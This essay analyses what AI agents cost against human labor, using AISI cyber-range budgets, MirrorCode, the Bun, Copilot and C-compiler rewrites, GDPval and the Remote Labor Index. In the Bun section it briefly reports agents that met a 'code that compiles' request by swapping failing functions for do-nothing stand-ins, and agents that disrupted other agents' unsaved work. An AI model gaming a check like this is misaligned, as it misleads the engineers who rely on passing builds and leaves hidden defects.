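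The fitted exponent, which comes from 289 tasks, deserves more trust than the illustration, which uses only round numbers. Other results are also consistent with an exponent near 1. No model finished AISI's simulated 20-hour cyberattack with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a job of 2 to 17 weeks would need between 120 million and 1 billion tokens. A recent model used up to 1 billion on a benchmark with tasks of about that length.

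The true exponent could be higher or lower. Tasks that need more tokens than the testers allowed never appear in the data, which makes long tasks look cheaper than they are. But agents complete short tasks far more often, so the cheapest of many successes on a short task will be unusually cheap, which makes long tasks look relatively expensive. The law also leaves out the cost of failed runs.

### How the budget changes the trend

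If a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, it also shortens a model's measured time horizon. AISI calculated horizons at an 80% success rate on its hacking exercises, first with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and then with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the lower limit to about 4 hours at the higher one. For the best current models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

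A budget 20 times as large lengthened the horizon sevenfold, which is a large return on spending. At Greenblatt's illustrative rate, a doubling for every eightfold increase in spending, the horizon would have grown less than threefold. The token limit per hour of human work did rise, from 1.25 million to 3.6 million. But a limit doesn't show how much was actually spent, which is also the main objection to Ord's hourly costs. Even the most expensive run in AISI's March tests cost less than $60, or 4% of what an expert would earn for 14 hours of work at $120 an hour.

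The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest exercise in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens. AISI says it can't calculate horizons for the newest models with the limit removed, because they fail too rarely.

Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the choice of budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving and could lead to very different forecasts. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew almost sixfold a year. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or growing 17-fold a year.

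Every model on a given trend line had the same token budget, so rising budgets don't explain either trend. This is some of the best evidence that longer horizons don't depend on higher spending, though it isn't conclusive because newer models may cost more per token.

McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models on six benchmarks. Newer models could do more of the tasks on all six, and on five they succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could do. They used fewer tokens for those tasks on four benchmarks, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

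### Rebuilding whole programs

Most coding benchmarks cost between $1 and $10 per task to run. Epoch AI and METR built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark with much larger budgets, to find the biggest software project that an AI system could complete alone. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program and test its own version on some examples, but it has no internet access. The 25 programs include tools for cryptography, data compression and biology. The agent's version must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests until the end, so an agent can't pass by memorizing the expected outputs.

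When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. No model had solved the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). Budgets had affected the preliminary results in April, because models ran out of tokens while still making progress on the harder programs (Axis of Ordinary, *Links for 2026-04-12*, 2026).

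Epoch AI's original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, and more for the largest programs, with no time limit. The current leaderboard drops the small programs and tests the other 15 in two programming languages each, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the 56% at launch. At the Bun rewrite's average price per token, 10 billion tokens would cost about $21,000, but a single agent would probably reach the seven-day limit before using that many.

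The best-documented case is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at 40 hours a week and $150 an hour.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time | 80 hours | 680 hours |
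| Engineer's cost | $12,000 | $102,000 |
| AI cost | $251 | $251 |
| AI cost as a share of engineer's | 2.1% | 0.25% |

A $10 limit would have stopped this run after 4% of the spending it needed.

The model failed under Epoch AI's strict rule because the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Cost per success is therefore undefined for this task, though most buyers would be happy with the result. If an engineer spent a full day finding and fixing the fault, the total cost would rise from $251 to $1,451, which is between 1.4% and 12% of the cost of doing the whole task by hand. The $251 covers only one run, and a buyer might have to pay for worse runs before getting one this good.

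The model may have seen gotree's code before, since all but three of the programs are public and their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs for which it found no signs and failed on some for which it did, so memorization can't explain most of the results, though it could still have lowered the cost of some.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter raised a different objection, that most of the programs are collections of standard functions which an agent can write one at a time. Epoch AI partly answers this by saying that the agent has to design the structure of the whole program itself. But the objection is still partly valid for cost. The agent can run the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, and it can test its work at any time for almost nothing, which is ideal for splitting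 a long job into checked steps. Commercial projects, even rewrites like Bun's, rarely come with such a complete specification.

One run on a larger program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI believes the most complex programs would take an engineer months. If this one would have taken three months of 160 hours each, the run cost 3.6% of the engineer's pay, but that is the cost of an attempt, not of a finished program. The run would also exceed the current leaderboard's seven-day limit, so a slow model could fail a task it might have finished with more time.

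### From no price to $168

Results on AISI's hardest test network show how quickly a task can go from impossible to affordable. The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a company with good security and took AISI five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, available by July 2026, never took over the network, but that two later models did so in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the costs.

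| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No price | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The median cost fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The change from July to September was much larger, since no budget in the test was enough in July. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

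The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The $168 is therefore not the cost of breaking into a real company with people defending it. But the result shows that an earlier model's failure can be a poor guide to what a later model can do.

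### Curves in place of single scores

AISI wants testers to publish curves instead of single scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same, along with comparing model generations at matching budgets over a wide range. They also want testers to report how many answers a model may submit, whether it is told if they are correct, and whether the budget goes to one run or several, because all of these changed the results.

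The main argument against testing at high budgets is expense. If scores rise with the logarithm of spending, each further stretch of the curve costs more to measure than all the previous ones combined. AISI is looking for ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. It still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, although it says that the limit understates what models can do. A fixed limit keeps new results comparable with old ones and makes the tasks hard enough that the best models sometimes fail.

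Most of these curves measure spending in tokens, which is enough to show whether extra spending still helps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that including cached text in the count makes little difference. A model can read only a limited amount at each step, so in long runs the counts with and without cached text grow in proportion, and switching between them moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. A buyer choosing between models still needs the curves in dollars.

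A tester who can't afford a full curve can still report how fast the score was rising when the money ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the limit $B$ with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 is treated as nearly flat. For example, a model that scores 57% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase, so its 60% is a poor estimate of what it could do with more. Calculating this requires only a record of when each success occurred, with no extra runs. On TerminalBench, all six models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's hacking exercises all ten were at 50 million.

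## What whole software projects have cost in practice

A benchmark run like those in MirrorCode ends when the agent submits its program. A company that replaces its own software also has to release and repair the new version, so bills from real projects can include costs that benchmarks leave out. But the accounts of these projects are case reports of single events, and they are weaker evidence in other ways. Nobody did the same project twice, once with agents and once with people, and most of the accounts come from employees of companies that sell AI coding tools.

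### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun's old code was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, which led to a long list of crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such memory mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, then started the agents on all 1,448.

Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that writing the Rust code took only about two of the 11 days. None of it worked at first, and the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then spend several days getting Bun's tests to pass. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

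The agents also needed supervision. Early on, some of them ran commands that interfered with other agents' unsaved work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced functions that had errors with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He fixed this by changing the instructions for the agents that reviewed the code.

Sumner imagined three engineers working for a year. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $900,000, compared with $165,000 for the tokens.

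| | Cost | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the merge | $165,000 | 18% |
| Tokens plus 11 days of Sumner's time at $1,200 a day | $178,000 | 20% |
| Three engineers for a year | $900,000 | 100% |

The one-year estimate is the least certain number here. To finish in that time, three people would each have to translate about 700 lines every working day, which seems fast even for mechanical work. Gergely writes that rewrites usually overrun, with a nine-month plan becoming 18 months because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. If Bun's engineers had needed two years, the tokens would have cost 9% as much as their wages.

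One migration done by hand also suggests that Sumner's estimate of the human cost is low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes how the software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript in 2021. About ten engineers worked on it for a year and a half, at an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. That is $21 to $42 a line, compared with $1.68 for Sumner's imagined team. The comparison is rough, because Sentry's engineers had to add type information that the old code lacked.

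### After the merge

Sumner merged the new code on May 14, but the first stable release came 14 weeks later, on August 20. Bun's tests had missed all 19 regressions he reported. For example, an agent left a placeholder value in the code that handles file names. This value cut the number of long names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit.

By July the team had also completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and set up continuous automated testing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. People review the fixes that result from this testing. The $165,000 does not include the cost of the security reviews, the testing or the human review of fixes.

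The bill also excludes the test servers, as Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* They probably cost little before the merge. Sumner's charts show 135 test runs, each split into as many as 142 parts, so at a hypothetical price of $1 a part the total would be at most about $19,000.

Work after the merge could have cost far more. Tom Lockwood, a software developer, found that Claude and Anthropic's staff were still working on the Rust code in late July. Between July 9 and July 27, the number of proposed changes from Bun's bot awaiting a decision rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood suggests that the rewrite may have cost nearly $800,000 by then, but he assumes spending of $10,000 a day and has no data for that figure. He also acknowledges that the Bun team never said the whole job had cost $165,000.

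The token bill was $735,000 less than the wage bill, which is $7,500 a day over the 98 days from merge to release. If finishing the rewrite cost more than this, the agents were no cheaper than Sumner's three engineers. However, the engineers' version would also have needed repairs, and much of the work that summer had little to do with the change of language. The release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), lists new features, over 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional compatibility tests since version 1.3.

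The delay also caused problems for users. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, who builds software on Bun, lists a series of release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with July 7. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open proposals for changes. Anthropic, however, had been using the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In one of Sumner's tests, building the same project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old version and 0.6 in the new one.

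### GitHub's Copilot runtime

In September 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, published a second large bill, for moving its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the program that manages the sessions and tools of GitHub's coding agents and sends their requests to AI models. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the move. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks.

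*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the project took around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. Three weeks at the $300,000 salary used above would add $18,000, although a senior engineer probably costs more.

"Whole team" is too vague to calculate a cost ratio from. The AI bill and Toub's time come to 15% of the wages of three engineers for one year, but only about 2% of the wages of ten engineers for two years.

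Toub's team replaced one component at a time while keeping the product running. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that a team can review before adding them to a program. The team shipped 135 releases during the port. Sumner had rejected this gradual approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Bun's agents finished their translation far sooner, but the project took about 15.5 weeks from its start to a stable release, slightly longer than the whole Copilot port.

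Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let programs in other languages use the new runtime, but the $120,000 and three weeks do not include their hours. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which is true only in a narrow sense, according to Jovanović (2026) in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

Jovanović also stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. Assuming a reviewer reads 500 lines an hour and charges $150 an hour, a full review would take 1,600 hours and cost $240,000, twice the price of the tokens. The average pull request had more than 6,000 lines and would have taken a day and a half to review at that rate. The port was cheap partly because the team relied on tests and selective review instead.

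### A C compiler written from scratch

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports the cost of a project that, unlike Bun and the Copilot runtime, had no old code to translate. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

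Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. This cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents worked without supervision for long stretches, but Carlini put a lot of effort into the tests and tools around them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in the Linux kernel, he wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established free compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. Each agent could then look for faults in different files.

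The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust that passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as several large open-source programs and the game Doom. Carlini's previous attempt, with Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project.

It still fell well short of a product. Carlini describes these gaps:

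- It called on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.
- Its own assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, were unreliable.
- It failed to build some projects.
- Programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

More money might not have closed these gaps. Carlini tried hard to fix several of them, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. In a review that Willison quotes, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write. Lockwood noted that by late July nobody had changed the code for months.

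Carlini writes that the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. He may well be right, but an employer wouldn't pay a programmer to write a compiler that is slower than one it can download for free. The project may still have been good value as a test of what models could do.

### What the three bills have in common

| | Bun | Copilot runtime | C compiler |
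|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill | About $165,000 before the merge | About $120,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Human supervision | One engineer for most of 11 days | Three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' reviews and other work | One researcher, mainly building tests and tools |
| Tests or specification | The old code and over a million checks | The old program and automated tests | GCC and existing compiler test suites |
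| Later repairs | 19 regressions, 11 security reviews, 14 weeks to a stable release | Unclear, with 135 releases during the port | Attempts often broke other features |
| Who estimated the human alternative | Sumner: three engineers, about a year | Toub: a whole team, one to two years | Carlini: many times the AI bill, no figure |

The three projects cost similar amounts per line of new code. Bun's Rust version cost 21 cents a line, based on the approximately 780,000 lines it had in July. The compiler cost 20 cents a line and the Copilot runtime 15. Only the two ports went into daily use, so the cost of producing code is a poor guide to the cost of a finished product.

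In all three projects, the agents could compare their work with something that already behaved correctly. Gergely thinks a firm that wants to repeat Bun's success needs an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and must be willing to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the project will go. He also thinks cheaper models could do some of the work, so a simpler project should cost much less.

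A live service is harder to check. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the system through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. But customers often rely on quirks that no test covers, so passing the test suite wasn't enough to show that the new code could be trusted. Anthropic used the old system as a reference and had teams of agents find and fix the differences. In a project like this, the cost of writing the code may be a poor guide to the total cost, because checking it can be most of the work.

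### What would have happened without AI

Anthropic spent $165,000 on a Bun rewrite that, by Sumner's account, would otherwise not have happened, so the $735,000 difference from the $900,000 wage bill for three engineers was not a saving. Sumner writes of the three-engineer version, "We never would've done that." Bun could not go a year without new features or bug fixes, so the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and go on fixing its memory faults one at a time.

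What a firm gains from having agents available depends on how much the finished project is worth to it. Let $V$ be that value, $H$ the cost of having people do the work, and $A$ the cost of having agents do it. If the firm goes ahead with the agents, its gain is

$$\text{gain} = \min(V, H) - A$$

If the project is worth more than people would charge for it, the firm would have hired them without AI, so the gain is the saving on labor, $H - A$. If it is worth less, the firm would have skipped the project, so the gain is the project's value minus the AI bill. The next table uses Sumner's figures and three invented values for the rewrite.

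| Value of the rewrite to the firm | Without agents | Gain from using agents |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500,000 | Hires three engineers | $735,000 |
| $400,000 | Keeps the old code | $235,000 |
| $100,000 | Keeps the old code | A loss of $65,000 |

Sumner's remark puts Bun in one of the last two rows. (The true cost of the human version would have been more than $900,000, because development would have been frozen for a year.) The rewrite's value includes the bug fixing it made unnecessary, which might be substantial. The new version fixed 128 bugs that people could reproduce in the last Zig release. But nobody has published an estimate of the rewrite's dollar value, so it is uncertain whether the gain is positive or negative.

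The Copilot port raises the same problem. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. If so, GitHub didn't save a year or two of a team's wages either.

This also makes the estimates of human labor less reliable. The Pragmatic Engineer observes that engineers usually make these estimates for projects they don't want to do, which encourages high numbers. Nobody has much reason to check whether a migration would cost $1 million or $5 million if it would be impractical at either price.

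A cost ratio of 18% is still a rough measure of capability, since it shows how cheaply agents can produce something that people could also produce. But adding up such savings across many firms would greatly overstate what AI had saved them, because some of the work is worth having only at the lower price.

### Projects that never publish a bill

Sumner didn't expect the rewrite to work. He had planned to spend a week testing whether a new model could do it, and he changed his mind when a large share of the tests began to pass. If they hadn't, he would probably have deleted the code and gone back to fixing bugs, and outsiders would never have learned what that week cost. Other teams must have abandoned similar attempts, but companies have little reason to announce them.

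Published bills come mostly from successful projects, but the cost per success should also include the money spent on failures. Anthropic reports that individual developers there migrated ten code packages in a month. In one case, Mike Krieger, who helps lead a product team, converted a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The success rate also depends on how many migrations people started and abandoned.

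How much failed projects change Bun's figures depends on how soon teams abandon them. The table shows what a success like Bun's would cost at different success rates, first if every failure costs the full $165,000 and then if teams give up after spending a fifth of that. Percentages are shares of the $900,000 wage bill.

| Attempts that succeed | Failures run to the end | Failures stop at $33,000 |
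|---|---|---|
| All | $165,000 (18%) | $165,000 (18%) |
| Half | $330,000 (37%) | $198,000 (22%) |
| One in four | $660,000 (73%) | $264,000 (29%) |
| One in ten | $1,650,000 (183%) | $462,000 (51%) |

Unpublished failures could easily double the ratio of agent cost to human cost, but agents would stay cheaper than people in this example unless more than four out of five attempts failed and each failure cost as much as a success. The $900,000 figure assumes that Bun's engineers would have succeeded, but human rewrites fail too. Engineer's Codex cites a 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

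Selection also happens earlier, when people choose which projects to attempt with agents. Rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, as Engineer's Codex explains, while the designers of a new product often don't know what they want until they have tried a few versions. A cost ratio from Bun or Copilot applies to large, well-tested programs that someone wants to reproduce in another language. Most programming isn't like that, and these reports don't give the cost of any project where the customer kept changing the requirements.

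## Comparisons with work people were paid to do

For the three software projects, the human baseline was an engineer's guess about work that no person did. Two benchmarks from 2025 are based on professional work with known or estimated hours and prices. GDPval, by OpenAI, contains office tasks that experts modeled on their own jobs. The Remote Labor Index, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains projects that freelancers completed for pay.

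### Whose wage counts

Most cost ratios divide the AI bill by a labor-cost equivalent, the wage bill for the same result:

$$H = \text{hours} \times \text{hourly wage} \times (1 + \text{overheads})$$

Overheads are an employer's extra costs, such as payroll taxes and benefits, as a share of wages. Each of the three terms involves a choice. The average GDPval task takes an experienced professional 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, and median US wages for the occupations involved come to about $54 an hour. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index charged an average of $633 for 28.9 hours of work, or $22 an hour. The next table applies both rates to the GDPval task and supposes that an agent does it for $36. (The 40% for overheads and the newcomer's doubled hours are also assumptions.)

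| Who would do the work | Labor cost | Agent's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced freelancer at $22 an hour | $148 | 24% |
| Experienced US employee, wages only | $361 | 10% |
| Experienced US employee, with 40% overheads | $505 | 7% |
| Newcomer who takes twice as long, with 40% overheads | $1,011 | 4% |

The ratio varies nearly sevenfold across the rows, although the agent does the same work for the same price in each. The right row depends on what the buyer would otherwise do. A firm that would have hired a freelancer should use the freelancer's price, while one that would have hired another employee should include overheads. A newcomer's hours are appropriate only if the realistic alternative is someone who has to learn the job first, as METR's workers did.

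Studies also use different wages, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. At the $120 an hour that Ord used, the agent in the example would cost 4.5% as much as an experienced employee, instead of the 10% in the table.

### GDPval and the price of an unchecked answer

The benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

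For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models' work has recognizable traits and Grok's sometimes included the name "Grok". Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated costs only for OpenAI's models. An expert's work on one of the 220 tasks was worth $361 on average, and GPT-5 cost 474 times less, or about 76 cents. But that comparison gives a useless answer the same value as a good one. The researchers therefore also priced a more realistic procedure, in which an expert runs the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

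$$\text{cost} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's bill, $R$ is the cost of the expert's review, $w$ is the model's win rate against human work, and $H$ is the cost of the expert doing the task. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time, which is worth $86 at median wages. If the expert instead reruns the model until a result is good enough, the cost-per-success formula gives $(M+R)/w$. The dollar figures below are calculated by applying these formulas to the paper's averages.

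| Model | Win rate | Model's bill | Try once, redo failures | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |
| Expert alone | | | $361 | $361 |

With review and rework included, GPT-5 saves 15% instead of 99.8%. Rework makes up 72% of the $307 cost, and review makes up nearly all the rest. Using GPT-4o costs more than not using AI, because the expert's review costs $86 and usually ends in rejection. A single try saves money only if the model wins more than about 24% of the time.

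The last column is less reliable because it assumes that attempts are independent. In other ways the calculation understates how well the models compare. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the instructions between attempts and get faster at reviewing. They also left out the cost of reviewing the human's work, though many employers would review it.

The standard for success matters even more. A result can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human's work, and the rest, about half, acceptable but weaker. If the same shares held for all of GPT-5's work that didn't win, 18% of its results would need redoing, and the cost of a task would drop from $307 to $151.

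However, about 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or nearly 2% of all its results, were catastrophic, for example because they recommended fraud or gave a wrong diagnosis. The paper's formula leaves out the losses these could cause. Suppose reviewers missed a quarter of them and each missed one cost the firm $10,000. The average loss would be $46 per task, which would use up most of the $54 that GPT-5 saves when the expert redoes everything that didn't win.

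### What better models change

Win rates have risen much higher since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At a win rate of 84.9%, with the other numbers unchanged, trying the model once and redoing its failures would cost $141 a task, or 39% of the expert's cost. This estimate is rough because the new rate includes ties and GPT-5.5 probably costs more to run than GPT-5. But even if GPT-5.5 cost $10 a task to run, the total would be only $151.

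Review is now the largest cost. It costs more than rework once the win rate passes about 76%, and a model that always succeeded would still cost $87 a task if an expert spent 109 minutes checking each result. A firm can avoid this cost by not checking. At GPT-5.5's win rate, review and rework together cost $141 a task and prevent a substandard result 15% of the time, so they are worth paying for only if a substandard result would cost the firm more than about $930, well above the price of the task. Many firms might reasonably accept that risk for routine documents, but a wrong diagnosis or a faulty contract could cost far more.

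The calculation is hard to update with later GDPval results because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models against each other on OpenAI's tasks, without a human baseline. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three were effectively tied, since the margins of error were about 25 points. The ratings show that models have kept improving relative to each other, but they don't measure how often an expert would have to redo the models' work.

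Newer models aren't always better at these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test, so Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Doing less work on each task lowers the cost of running the model, but the firm loses money overall if even a few more results need redoing. At $361 for each redone task, one extra failure in 100 adds an average of $3.61 per task, nearly five times what GPT-5 cost to run.

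### Freelance projects with known prices

Nobody bought the work in GDPval, and its prices come from hours that the experts reported themselves. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief and a price. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. Half the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

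An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare its result with what the freelancer delivered and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists but found that a result could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

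At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the testers had also improved the scaffold. It now includes more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that critiques the work until it approves the result or the money runs out.

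GPT-5.5 scored much higher on GDPval (84.9%) than on the freelance projects (6.3%), mainly because the work is different. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which AI models do well, while the freelance projects mostly require images, video, sound or 3D models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the freelance projects aren't necessarily more valuable because they take longer, since two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average project.

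### When cheap attempts are a good deal

The testers didn't publish the cost of each attempt, but they limited spending per project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists a $30 limit for the original tests. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the maximum cost per success, not counting the cost of any checking.

| Agent | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Most a success could have cost |
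|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

If each attempt at a $633 project costs $30 and one in 40 succeeds, a success costs $1,200, nearly twice as much as the freelancer. The true costs are lower than those in the table because most runs ended before they reached the limit. For example, if Fable 5 spent an average of $40 per project, a success would have cost about $250. So we can't tell from these limits whether Fable 5 is cheaper per success than a freelancer.

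The projects Manus completed had a total price of $1,720, or $7.17 for each of the 240 projects it tried. A client who gave Manus every project first, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would have saved money only if an attempt and its check together cost less than $7.17 on average. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per check, which costs about $9 at $47 an hour, the value of GDPval's reviewers' time, so the client would have lost money even if Manus had been free.

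The same calculation for Fable 5 depends on which projects it completed. If they had the average price of $633, trying it on every project would save money as long as each attempt cost less than about $91 on top of the cost of checking the work. If they were as cheap as the projects Manus completed, which averaged $287, the limit would be about $36 per attempt.

A low success rate doesn't raise the cost per completed project if the client knows which projects will succeed and gives the agent only those. The early successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualizations. A client who sent an agent only such work might have paid little more than the price of one attempt for each success, even though the agent failed 97.5% of the benchmark's projects.

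The length of a project is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased, whereas on METR's software tasks they fell. The models still could not do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music. A client therefore has to learn from experience which kinds of work to delegate, and the failed attempts add to the cost.

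Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings leaves out that cost. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which AI lowers the price of completing all the projects, using the cheapest successful method for each:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{freelancer's price},\ \text{cheapest successful AI's cost})}{\sum \text{freelancer's price}}$$

When every agent fails a project, the autoflation formula uses the freelancer's price and ignores the money spent on the agents. If Manus were the only agent and each attempt cost $30, autoflation would be 1.1%, but a client who paid for all 240 attempts would have spent 3.8% more than without AI. The formula gives the right saving only for a client who can predict which projects the agents will complete.

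### Earnings and costs

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) was an early attempt to score models in dollars. Miserendino and colleagues tested whether language models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering by adding up the pay attached to the jobs a model completed. The Remote Labor Index also reports this kind of figure, under the name "dollars earned".

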